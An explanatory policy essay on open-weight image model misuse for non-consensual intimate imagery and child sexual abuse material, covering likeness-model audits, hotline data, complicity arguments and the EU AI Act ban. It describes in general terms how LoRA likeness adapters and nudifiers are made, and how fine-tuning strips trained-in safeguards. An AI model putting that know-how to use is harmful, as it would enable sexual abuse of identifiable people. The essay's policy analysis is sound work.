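# What open model releasers should do after their models are misused

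## What can a releaser still see and control once the weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers publish them for research, for other companies to build on and for hobbyists to experiment with, but some people use them to build versions for abuse. Abuse of image and video models mainly involves non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or generated. Text models are misused for cyberattacks.

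After a model is misused, the releaser (the person or organisation that published the weights) could withdraw it, say more about the training data, refuse the abusive versions, work with the sites that host them, or build the next model differently. How much these steps achieve depends on what the releaser can still see and control, which is much less than a company running an online service can.

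### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model produces from a given input. For an image model such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, training means adding noise to captioned pictures and adjusting the weights until the model can remove the noise. The finished model can then turn pure noise and a line of text into a new picture. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers, so that every request passes through machines they control, but Stability AI let people download the weights.

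Stable Diffusion is a base model, an original release from which others make their own versions. These versions are called derivatives, and people can make them by training the model further, merging it with another, compressing it or adding a file of extra weights. A fine-tune is a derivative made by further training on a smaller set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who trains a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Someone could use the same procedure with photographs of a classmate to generate pictures of that person.

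Retraining all the weights takes expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost by freezing the base model and learning a small correction to it. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the correction needs about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The resulting file, a LoRA adapter, works only when loaded with the base model, which can then draw a particular person, style or subject. An adapter that reproduces one real person's appearance is called a likeness model. Hawkins and colleagues found that some uploaders had made theirs from as few as 20 pictures, on consumer hardware.

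An adapter needs its base model, so uploaders have a reason to say which one it fits. How much a releaser can find out depends heavily on this habit.

### From developer to victim

Black Forest Labs released the image model Flux in August 2024. Its weights are on Hugging Face, a hosting platform that stores and distributes models. When Hawkins and colleagues looked, the most popular version there had over 1.2 million downloads in a month, and the platform listed more than 3,000 Flux derivatives. Someone with no connection to the company can download Flux, collect pictures of a woman from her Instagram account, train an adapter on them and upload it to Civitai, a hosting platform popular with people who make and use image models. Strangers can then download the adapter and run it with Flux on their own computers. Black Forest Labs takes no part in any step after the first download.

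That route still requires a user who is willing to install software, a requirement that nudifiers remove. A nudifier is a service or tool that turns a clothed photograph of a person into a fake nude, and the typical one is a website where users upload a photograph and pay. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski et al., 2024) examined 20 of these sites in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that the user should have the subject's consent. Half offered to depict the subject in sexual acts. Five sold their highest-paying customers access through an API, a connection that lets other software call the service, so one nudifier can supply several others. There may be three or four parties between the releaser and the victim.

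Gibson and colleagues, however, studied the storefronts, not the models running behind them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) traces nearly 200 nudifying programs to open-source face-swapping models, a line of tools that began in 2017 and developed separately from the big general-purpose image models. Their output often looks fake but still harms people. When a fake nude appears in the news, neither a releaser nor its critics can assume that the releaser's model made it.

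### What goes and what stays

Once the weights are public, the releaser cannot recall copies, see how they are used, or enforce filters. Deleting the official file does not remove the copies on other people's disks, and the releaser receives none of the prompts or images from those copies. A hosted service can block a prompt or scan an image before the customer receives it, but a person running the model at home can leave out such checks. Safeguards trained into the weights are somewhat harder to remove than a separate filter, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, judge the methods for open-weight models immature because people with the skill to fine-tune can often reverse them.

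Offenders understand that cloud-based generators are easier to monitor than models they run themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline that finds CSAM online and has it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes dark web forums where members warn each other off cloud-based generators for fear of being monitored and traced. Some of those forums ban users who try these generators.

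The releaser keeps more than people tend to assume.

| What the releaser keeps | What it can do with it | Where that stops |
|---|---|---|
| The official copy | Remove it, replace it, or set conditions for downloading it | Copies that others already hold or re-upload |
| The licence | Forbid abusive uses and give hosts a ground for removing derivatives | Anonymous users who ignore it |
| The documentation | Warn users, and describe the training data and known misuse | Anyone who never reads it |
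| Its own paid service | Filter requests, keep logs, close accounts | Everything that runs elsewhere |
| Its name | Object to abusive derivatives that trade on it | Derivatives under another name |
| Contacts with hosting platforms | Reach staff who can take a derivative down | Sites that do not answer |
| The next version | Change the training data and the safeguards | Users who stay with the old one |

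Nearly all the controls in the middle column work through platforms and commercial customers, which have a reputation or business to protect, or through new users, who take the first copy on offer. They do little to stop a determined offender who already has the weights on a laptop. They can still make abuse harder for everyone else, including nudifier customers, who pay precisely to avoid the technical work.

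Even before release, a releaser cannot freely test whether its model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the UK, making or possessing CSAM is a crime even if a model generated it, so a safety tester who asks a model for such an image and gets one has made illegal material. In the United States, prosecutors can charge production under child abuse law when the image depicts a real child and under obscenity law when it is wholly synthetic, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Many other countries have comparable bans, though the EU has no uniform one. The British government has moved to let designated bodies test models, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that no law requires companies to test before deployment or to share what they find.

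Without such authority, a developer has to test indirectly, for example by checking separately whether the model can depict children and whether it produces adult sexual content. A model that does both can combine them unless a safeguard prevents it.

The difficulty with adult NCII is different, because testing for nudity is lawful in most places but a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. Ding and Suresh note that CSAM tools can compare files against databases of images that authorities have confirmed as illegal. Such a database is much harder to build for adults, because two similar pictures can differ only in consent.

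### How misuse comes to a releaser's notice

With no logs of its own, a releaser hears about misuse from other people, usually late.

Victims' reports are one source of information about misuse. In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of imagery the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The CADE Project warns that some of these images may have been faked without AI. Many adults never report. According to Ding and Suresh, they are reluctant to deal with the criminal justice system or lack the money or stamina for long takedown procedures.

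Hotlines see more of the supply chain. The Internet Watch Foundation is one of the few with legal authority to search for CSAM as well as act on public reports, and its analysts read the forums where offenders trade tools. They counted 202 models on offer on a single dark web forum in December 2025, some of them likeness models of identified abuse victims and child actors.

Police learn of misuse through investigations. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported an operation across 19 countries against a group distributing fully AI-generated CSAM. The operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. Regulators can question companies directly. Journalists tend to trace payments and search results; NBC News, whose 2023 reporting Ding and Suresh cite, described customers who found deepfake sellers through Google and paid by Visa or Mastercard. Researchers audit hosting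 platforms, as the European non-profit AI Forensics did with Hugging Face.

A victim has the image but usually doesn't know what made it, and an academic auditor has a list of models but no images. A releaser needs both kinds of evidence to connect a harm to its own model, and can seldom get them from just one of these observers.

### What "Deepfakes on Demand" counted

Hawkins and colleagues carried out the fullest public audit of likeness models using only data that a releaser could have looked up itself. They queried the public interfaces of Civitai and Hugging Face and analysed the metadata (names, tags, descriptions, upload dates and download counts).

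They first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which in practice meant a photorealistic likeness of a real person. By December 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the platform launched in November 2022. Four in five carried a LoRA tag. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the ordinary sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploads were concentrated among 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975 of the models.

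They also hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from the two platforms, excluding those with very few downloads. About 2,080 were likeness models, and 96% of those depicted women. The 96% applies only to this hand-labelled set, although it is often quoted alongside the figure of 35,000. In the larger collection, women were the subject of 97 of the 100 most downloaded models.

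For a releaser the comparison between base models is the most useful part.

| Share of derivatives that were likeness models | Hugging Face | Civitai | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.28% | 11% | 7.3% |
| Flux | 14.5% | 35% | 29% |

In December 2024, about four months after Flux's release, 44.3% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai were likeness models. The monthly count of new "Celebrity" models had jumped in August, the month Flux appeared. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to better image quality and cheaper customisation. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, such as Civitai's own growth. Although the company could no longer see how people used Flux, it could have watched the share of likeness models among Flux adapters climb month by month on public pages.

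Metadata shows that a file exists, when someone posted it, what the uploader said it was for and roughly how often people downloaded it. It can also provide some evidence of a lack of consent. None of the model cards (the pages describing each model) that the team examined on Hugging Face mentioned the consent of the person depicted, although the platform's rules required it.

The data do not establish what people made with the models. Only 77 of the 34,439 models carried the tag "nude" and 46 the tag "nsfw", while 14.5% carried "sexy". Perhaps most downloaders wanted ordinary portraits, or perhaps uploaders avoided explicit words because Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual depictions of real people without clearly banning the likeness models themselves. Hawkins and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, with some support. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 14 depicted people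 who work in adult entertainment, and some uploaders hinted in their descriptions of other models that the model tended to remove clothing. This is good evidence of intent for some of the models, but it does not give a rate of NCII for all of them.

Download counts have similar limits. The average is about 430 per model, but this doesn't show how many people used a model or how many images they made, because one collector can account for hundreds of downloads and one file can produce thousands of images or none. The team generated no images with the models, for ethical reasons, so it could not test what they produce. Uploaders' tags can be wrong and the same model can appear on both platforms, but the total probably understates how many likeness models exist because it leaves out any that people trade privately. Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models, during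 the study, but the counts came from public interfaces and don't depend much on who does the counting.

A hosted service allows a much more direct measurement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (January 2026) estimated from a sample that Grok, Elon Musk's image tool, had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. Nobody can sample Flux's output this way, because it stays on private machines unless someone posts it.

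### The hotline figures

Hotlines do see images, and their counts are rising. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, up from about 7,000 the year before. Videos accounted for the increase, rising from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting videos from each year's total shows that still images fell by about a third, to the 4,586 given in the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

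*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported in October that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first six months of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images where analysts recorded age and sex. The article's 2025 total of 4,512 is slightly below the foundation's annual figure, but the difference barely changes the increase. Because 2025 was a low year for still images, 2024 is the fairer comparison, and the monthly rate in the first half of 2026 was about 1.8 times the 2024 rate.

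The foundation is open about how much these counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also has reasons to think they are too low. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates that it is, so as fakes become more realistic, more of them are counted as photographs. Material that offenders keep offline or share through encrypted channels never reaches the hotline.

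The foundation judges that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice for offenders". Bengio and colleagues likewise call modified open-weight image models the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. The foundation does not break its totals down by model, so it bases this judgement on what its analysts see in forums and files, including adapters that offenders trained on images of known victims. Several open video models came out in 2025, offenders took them up at once, and the video count rose more than 260-fold that year, which suggests that the models played a part. The foundation says only that they "may also have contributed", and this caution is reasonable because the totals also depend on how much the foundation searches.

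No published figure shows how much of this material came from any one releaser's model. Generated files sometimes carry metadata naming the model, software and adapters used to make them, so a hotline could give a releaser a partial answer if asked. Offenders can remove this metadata, so the answer would cover only the files that still have it.

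## Why would a releaser owe anything for what other people do with its model?

When someone trains an adapter on a classmate's photographs and makes sexual images of her, the developer of the base model has usually never heard of either person, and its licence may well forbid what happened. The developer did not commit the abuse, so if it owes the victim anything, it must be for another reason.

An obligation to respond once abuse comes to light is different from blame for the original release and legal liability for the abuse, though people often confuse the three. People can owe a response without being to blame. A shopkeeper who unknowingly sells a ladder to a burglar has done nothing wrong, but should still help when the police ask who bought it, and shouldn't sell the burglar another one. Ideas about blame still help to show when such an obligation arises and how heavy it is.

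### Contributing to a wrong without joining in

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. A complicit person makes a causal contribution, or a potential one, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. A contributor is less directly involved, like someone who gives money to a Boy Scout's project without joining the troop. In Lepora and Goodin's account, contributors are complicit if they know about the wrong and know that their own actions contribute to it, even if they don't want it to happen.

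An online commentary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the theory out as a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the wrong is, C is how large the contribution is, and S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is how responsible the contributor is for the contribution, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and what they knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame, because R is zero. If a releaser detests what abusers do with its model, S is zero, but that removes only the second half of the formula.

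Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose B is 1, C is 0.2 and S is 0. If the developer had only a vague idea of the misuse at release, R might be 0.1 and blame 0.02. If a detailed report then raises R to 0.8 and the developer keeps distributing the model as before, blame for the continued distribution is 0.16, eight times as much, even though the model and the abuse haven't changed.

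How much someone contributes to misuse depends partly on whether they can reverse their contribution. A releaser can't take back the copies people already have, but it can still decide whether to keep offering downloads from its official page.

### The reasons for a continuing duty

Sexual misuse of image models was foreseeable long before most of today's models came out. In December 2017, Reddit users were already making fake nudes of celebrities with a face-swapping model (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Training a model on a few photographs of one person is now a standard technique among people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026, *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned*). If people who hand out powerful tools should prepare for the misuse they can reasonably predict, releasers of image models should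 prepare for sexual misuse.

But a releaser can predict that some people will misuse its model without being able to predict a particular victim, just as a camera maker can predict that some customers will photograph people without consent. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that some problems appear only after release despite careful checks. Foreseeability is a good reason for a releaser to have an address for reports and someone who reads them, but a weaker reason to blame it for each image.

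The argument from causal contribution is that someone who provides an essential part of the means bears some responsibility for the result. An adapter contains a person's appearance, but the ability to draw a realistic body in any pose comes mostly from the base model. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame someone for an event over which they had no control, and that computing often hides who influenced what. There are also many other contributors. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian identify 11 categories of technology behind AI-generated NCII, from training datasets to search engines and payment processors.

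The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody answers for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits her warning for machine learning. Having many contributors doesn't excuse any of them. Lepora and Goodin discuss bomber pilots who each do a small part of a raid. Usually, some of the people killed by one pilot's bombs would have survived if that pilot hadn't dropped them. Similarly, some victims of a popular image model's misuse probably wouldn't have been targeted without it, even if no one can identify them.

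Even a blameless releaser may have a duty to help because it is able to. The victim is suffering serious harm, messaging a hosting platform takes little effort, and the abuser won't do it. Search engines and banks may well have duties for the same reason, but only the releaser can change its next model, and it can object to a derivative under its own licence.

The releaser also benefits from openness, because outside developers improve its model for free and downloads build its reputation. Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "ownership without liability", meaning that software owners keep the advantages of ownership while escaping responsibility for harm. Openness also gives abusers access to the model, so it seems fair that a releaser who gains from openness should bear some of the burden of dealing with abuse. This argument is strong for a company that uses a free model to attract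 paying customers, but weak for a student who publishes one as coursework.

The strongest of these reasons is that the releaser's knowledge changes. The releaser keeps supplying copies after release day, one each time someone downloads the official file. Once it has a credible report of misuse, it knows what those copies may contribute to and can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

Every releaser of a popular image model already knows that someone abuses it, so if general knowledge were enough, all of them would have to stop. A report that names a particular adapter gives the releaser something specific to act on, and the proper response may be much narrower than withdrawing the base model. Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be the right choice. Their examples come from humanitarian work, including the refugee camps around Rwanda after the 1994 genocide, where the killers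 used refugees as human shields. An agency may have to feed a warlord's men because civilians will otherwise starve. Open models also have users who would lose out if a model were withdrawn, including researchers who need continued access to repeat experiments and hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own machines. A releaser may conclude that these uses justify leaving the model up, but after a report it has to weigh them against the abuse.

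If releasers have duties only when they know about misuse, they have a reason not to look for it. A company could protect itself by never reading the abuse reports it receives. Lepora and Goodin's standard addresses this by including what a contributor *should* have known.

### How the makers of a deepfake tool saw it

Some developers avoid looking at evidence of misuse. In an interview study of an open-source face-swapping project, one of the project's leaders said that crash logs sometimes revealed pornographic uses of the software. He found the logs useful for fixing bugs, but tried not to read those details because he couldn't stop the users anyway.

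For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people from the project, including developers, moderators and users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. The researchers chose the project because it had taken a public stand against non-consensual pornography, so the interviewees had thought about misuse more than most.

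The project's participants gave several reasons for thinking they had little responsibility. One was that the licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose. "There is no takesies-backsies", one participant said, although the project's leaders had chosen that licence. Another reason was that the original face-swapping code was already everywhere and rival tools would fill any gap. Others said that the software was only a tool and compared themselves to paint manufacturers or the makers of Photoshop. Leaders had discussed a filter against pornographic content and a watermark, but many participants thought both pointless because users could delete them from the code. One leader feared that restrictions would drive people to a copy of the project with no ethical rules at all.

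The same people used several means of control. They published a statement of acceptable uses, refused technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked for such help. Some of this followed pressure from companies they depended on. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted its code, had put it behind a login. A leader adopted a code of conduct and removed pornographic images from old discussion threads to get the login requirement lifted.

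Widder and colleagues relied mainly on what participants told them about one unusual project, and they did not measure whether refusing help reduced abuse. But the interviews are good evidence that developers who describe themselves as powerless may still control their own work, their forums and the position they take in public. The interviews also show that a platform can get developers to do things they had not done out of conscience alone.

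### What the objections get right

The comparison with paint is partly right. Ding and Suresh distinguish general models that people misuse from technology built to produce NCII. The makers of DeepNude, an early nudifier, trained it on images of women, and it did not work on men. Releasing a general image model is different, and its misuse does not make the release wrong in itself. But design still affects how often people misuse a tool. One of the face-swap participants thought that built-in restrictions would stop many users who only wanted the end result, though not skilled programmers. A base model's generality also doesn't excuse derivatives with a narrow purpose, such as an adapter made to depict one private woman. A releaser can act against that adapter while leaving the base model up.

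A related objection is that the abuser chooses freely and is therefore solely responsible. But the man who makes the images can be fully to blame while someone who knowingly helps him is partly to blame, and complicity by definition involves somebody else's wrongdoing. Advocates of free software make a more practical objection. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms that forbid torture. It considers them unenforceable, and if every developer added a different moral condition, nobody could comply with them all. That is a serious argument against restrictive licences, but it does not show that a developer should ignore a report or go on helping an abuser.

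The hardest objection is that a releaser's restraint may achieve little if an abuser can switch to another model in five minutes. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recommend judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models and older technology. An analyst describes the threat, the risk and defences that would exist without open models, the evidence of added risk, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and what remains uncertain. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked against this list were incomplete.

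They then applied the framework to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, but that was in February 2024, and models have since become far better at it. For NCII they found "considerable marginal risk". Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models also let users fine-tune on a specific person and share the result with people with no technical skill, and users could easily get around the safeguards. The paper's 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have an interest in openness, so this finding is harder to dismiss as hostility to open release.

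The objection from substitutes is stronger for some files than for others. It has some force for a popular base model that thousands of people already have, because one more official download may change little. It has almost none for an adapter made to depict a private person, since probably nobody else has made one. Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar distinction on practical grounds. They consider it infeasible to stop image models from spreading, but "feasible and warranted" to crack down on models tailored for NCII. Lawson (2013) goes further and argues that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are blameworthy even if their own part makes no difference. That would give a releaser a reason to dissociate itself from abuse, but it doesn't show which steps would protect anyone.

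AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supports the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes without consent, but not holding providers liable for every conceivable misuse. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue in *Addition to the AI Act* that if a third party strips out a model's safeguards, liability should fall on that party and not on the original provider. According to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, AlgorithmWatch is concerned that overregulation would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large corporations that already dominate it.

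Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million in rented computing. Smaller developers who can't afford that build on open models. If unlimited liability scared releasers off, many of these developers would have to rent models from a large company instead. A closed provider can watch its users and block them, so it also runs less risk of paying for what they do with its model.

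But this is a case for limiting damages, and it leaves room for a duty to respond. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want to protect providers who both have reasonable safeguards and take corrective action after misuse. They would also exempt systems whose safeguards users can bypass only "with considerable effort", but they don't define how much effort that is. This test is hard to apply to open weights, because a skilled person may need little effort to bypass the safeguards and everyone else can then download the result. Greens/EFA's *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU* quotes a stricter demand, that companies take "all necessary measures" to prevent misuse of systems that generate realistic images. No open-weight releaser could meet that demand if it is read literally, since no known measure survives every modification.

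### Recalls, patches and retractions

Other fields already deal with products that turn out to be harmful after release. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes writes to registered owners, who bring their cars in because they want brakes that work. A model releaser usually has no list of its users, and an abuser won't hand back a model that does what he wants. As in a product recall, though, the releaser and the hosting platforms can stop supplying new copies, even though the old ones stay in use.

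A researcher who finds a security flaw in a company's software typically reports it privately, gives the company time to write a fix and publishes the details later. This works because most users want the fix. It would work less well for models, because people who use a model for abuse don't want it fixed, and a detailed account of how they modified it could teach others to do the same. Releasers could still copy the early steps by publishing a contact for reports, acknowledging each report promptly and giving a date by which they will answer it.

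Copies of retracted research also stay in circulation. Journals normally leave a retracted paper online with a notice, so that readers stop relying on its findings. A paper loses much of its use when people stop believing it, but a model generates images just as well with a warning attached. The warning is useful mainly to people acting in good faith, such as a company choosing a base model or a host deciding whether to accept derivatives of it. A permanent page explaining what went wrong is more useful to them than a dead link.

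### One adapter, four parties

Suppose a man collects 20 pictures of a former colleague from her social media and uses them to train an adapter for a general image model. He uploads the adapter to a hosting platform under her name, hinting that it works well for nudes. Another person sets up a Space, a Hugging Face page that runs a model in the browser, to load the adapter so that visitors don't have to install any software. The woman finds fake nudes of herself online and reports the adapter to the host, the Space's operator and the base model's developer.

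| Party | Its part in the abuse | What it owes after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter maker | Chose her, trained on her pictures and invited sexual use | Delete the adapter and the pictures, disclose where else he posted them, compensate her |
| Demo operator | Picked the adapter and made it usable by anyone | Shut the page, stop generating images of her, keep records the police may need |
| Host | Stored the adapter and supplied it to strangers | Remove it and the page, look for copies, review the uploader's other models, tell her the outcome |
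| Developer of the base model | Supplied the general ability to make images | Check which model the adapter fits, press the host to act, record the case and use it in planning the next release |

The adapter maker owes the most because he knew whom he was targeting and shared the purpose of the people who made the images. Qiwei and colleagues' account of harm to the person depicted implies that he had wronged her even before anyone generated a nude, because it counts a model that keeps someone's recognisable likeness without consent as a violation of dignity. A label saying that the image is fake does not undo that violation.

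The demo operator comes next, because the operator chose this adapter and is one step from the finished image. If the page had let visitors load any adapter, the operator would have known less about her and would be in much the same position as a host. Hosts handle too many files to know each one, so their share grows sharply when they receive a report. They also have the most effective remedy, since they can delete the file from the place where strangers find it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) notes that GitHub has removed deepfake projects after users flagged them, though it left the face-swapping project up.

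The base developer is furthest from the images. Its model was essential to this adapter but not to the abuse, because the man could have trained an adapter on a rival's model. The developer does not owe her compensation for his choices, and one adapter would not normally oblige it to withdraw a model that many others use properly. It would bear more responsibility if it had advertised how well the model copies real faces, or if it kept receiving such reports. A pattern like the large share of likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues found among Flux adapters should make a developer reconsider the model as well as the individual files.

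## What does the law require once misuse is observed or reported?

The developer in that example may also have a legal duty, depending on where people can get the model. Under an EU ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026, whether a general image generator is legal depends partly on whether its provider can correct reported misuse. Britain has made it a crime to supply tools built for abuse. Australia regulates the platforms that distribute models. US federal law requires websites to remove the images but has no equivalent rule for the models.

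### The EU ban

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices that the EU bans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to that list. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that produce CSAM, including wholly synthetic material.

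The adult ban covers only realistic intimate images of identifiable people. It does not cover cartoons, realistic nudes that depict no identifiable person, or edits that change only the background of an existing intimate picture. Companies may still develop a model's ability to generate images of bodies. They may also offer a tool for making intimate images of real people, provided it has a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

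The CSAM ban has an exception where national law provides a defence. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the example of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The exception helps testers in countries that already have a defence, but doesn't create one elsewhere.

### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider is, roughly, a person or company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Article 5(1a) sets out when a provider breaks the ban, which can be written in shorthand as:

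banned = P or (F and not S)

P means that the system is intended to make the forbidden material. A website that sells fake nudes of strangers meets this condition, and adding a filter would not make it legal.

F and S matter for general tools. F means that the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". S means that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. On the most natural reading, a provider with good filters but no way to deal with reports does not satisfy S.

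Few releasers of photorealistic image models could now claim that sexual misuse was unforeseeable. "Reproducible" probably excludes a one-off image that nobody can generate again, but users of a popular model can usually repeat a method that works. Most disputes are therefore likely to be about technical modification and safeguards.

The regulation does not define "significant technical modification". Rewording a prompt surely doesn't count, and retraining a model on thousands of pictures to undo its safety training surely does. A LoRA adapter is harder to classify because making one requires collecting pictures and running a training program, but someone who downloads the finished file only has to select it from a menu. The adapter looks like a significant modification if a court considers what its maker did, but much less so if it considers what the typical user does.

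The wording better supports holding the adapter's maker responsible, because "modification" refers to a change in the system and the maker made that change. On that reading, the base developer isn't responsible under F for what the adapter adds, but it would still be responsible for anything the unmodified model can do, such as undressing a person in an uploaded photograph. A developer that built adapter loading into its own app and promoted likeness models there would also have a weak case against being held responsible.

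The words "observed or reported misuse" give a victim's report some legal force. They don't set a deadline, and the regulation doesn't separately require the provider to reply to the victim. But a provider that does nothing risks no longer meeting one of the conditions that keep its system legal.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 adds some detail by giving examples of safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, although recitals aren't binding by themselves. Some of these safeguards remain more effective than others after a model's weights are published.

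| Safeguards in recital 12 | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning, refusal training | Remain in every copy, though skilled users can often undo them |
| Prompt guardrails, output filters, abuse detection | Work only where someone runs them alongside the model |
| Usage restrictions | Remain in the licence, and depend on someone enforcing it |
| Notice-and-action mechanisms (a way to report abuse and get a response) | Work as long as the releaser has staff to handle reports |

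A preventive measure is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the forbidden output or makes it sufficiently less likely. Bengio and colleagues judge the available methods for open-weight models immature, so a releaser could use the best ones and still be unable to show that they make the forbidden output much less likely. The test also covers foreseeable ways around a safeguard, but only those that need no significant technical modification.

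Under recital 12, a provider should take adequate corrective measures, within what is reasonable for the specific system, when someone observes or reports that users have bypassed the safeguards. What is reasonable depends partly on the "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The recital also suggests that a provider with effective control over its system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. A releaser doesn't have that control over downloaded copies, so a regulator could hardly blame it for failing to recall them.

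That leniency probably does not justify doing nothing on the grounds that published weights can't be corrected. Most of the measures still possible, such as changing the official download or contacting a hosting platform, take little effort, and it is hard to see why they would be unreasonable for an open release. Recital 12 also mentions release strategy only when it discusses correction. For prevention, it calls for measures that are reasonable for the specific system, so a developer that knows it will be able to correct little after release has more reason to get prevention right beforehand.

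### Are bare weights an "AI system"?

All of this assumes that Article 5 applies to a published model. The new points ban certain AI *systems*, and the AI Act distinguishes systems from models. Recital 97 describes models as essential components that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. On this reading, a developer would need safeguards for its own Hugging Face Space that runs the model in the browser, which is a system, but not for the downloadable weights, which are only a component.

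There are good arguments against such a narrow reading. The provider test refers to a system's training and architecture, which are mostly properties of the model inside it. Recital 12 would also have little reason to mention open-source releases if they all fell outside the ban, although some of them are complete programs with an interface. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to practices banned by Article 5. But that exemption only matters once something counts as a system.

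Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital rights group, considers it far from obvious that the ban covers distributing weights in the same way as a finished system. He still concludes that uploading an adapter made to undress people is illegal. The two positions are compatible only if an abusive purpose can turn a component into a system, and the regulation has no such rule. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief published two months before the ban applied, still recommended that the new rules cover misuse of open-weight models, so Shultz and colleagues evidently did not take this coverage for granted.

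Many releasers publish weights together with a program that runs them, and this combination is easier to treat as a system than a weights file alone. A releaser that relies on this distinction takes a risk, because a court would probably be reluctant to let a provider escape the ban by leaving out the interface.

The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on how the bans apply until 8 January 2027. The final version is unlikely to settle how to interpret them. *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, which introduced the Commission's earlier guidance on Article 5, describes that guidance as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

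### Who is responsible for a modified model?

If a stranger modifies a model for abuse, the numerical test in the AI Act does not determine whether the stranger has become the provider, because the test belongs to a different part of the law.

That part deals with general-purpose AI models. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), these are models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and were trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. Someone who modifies one becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this criterion is indicative, not a fixed rule. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold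 for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

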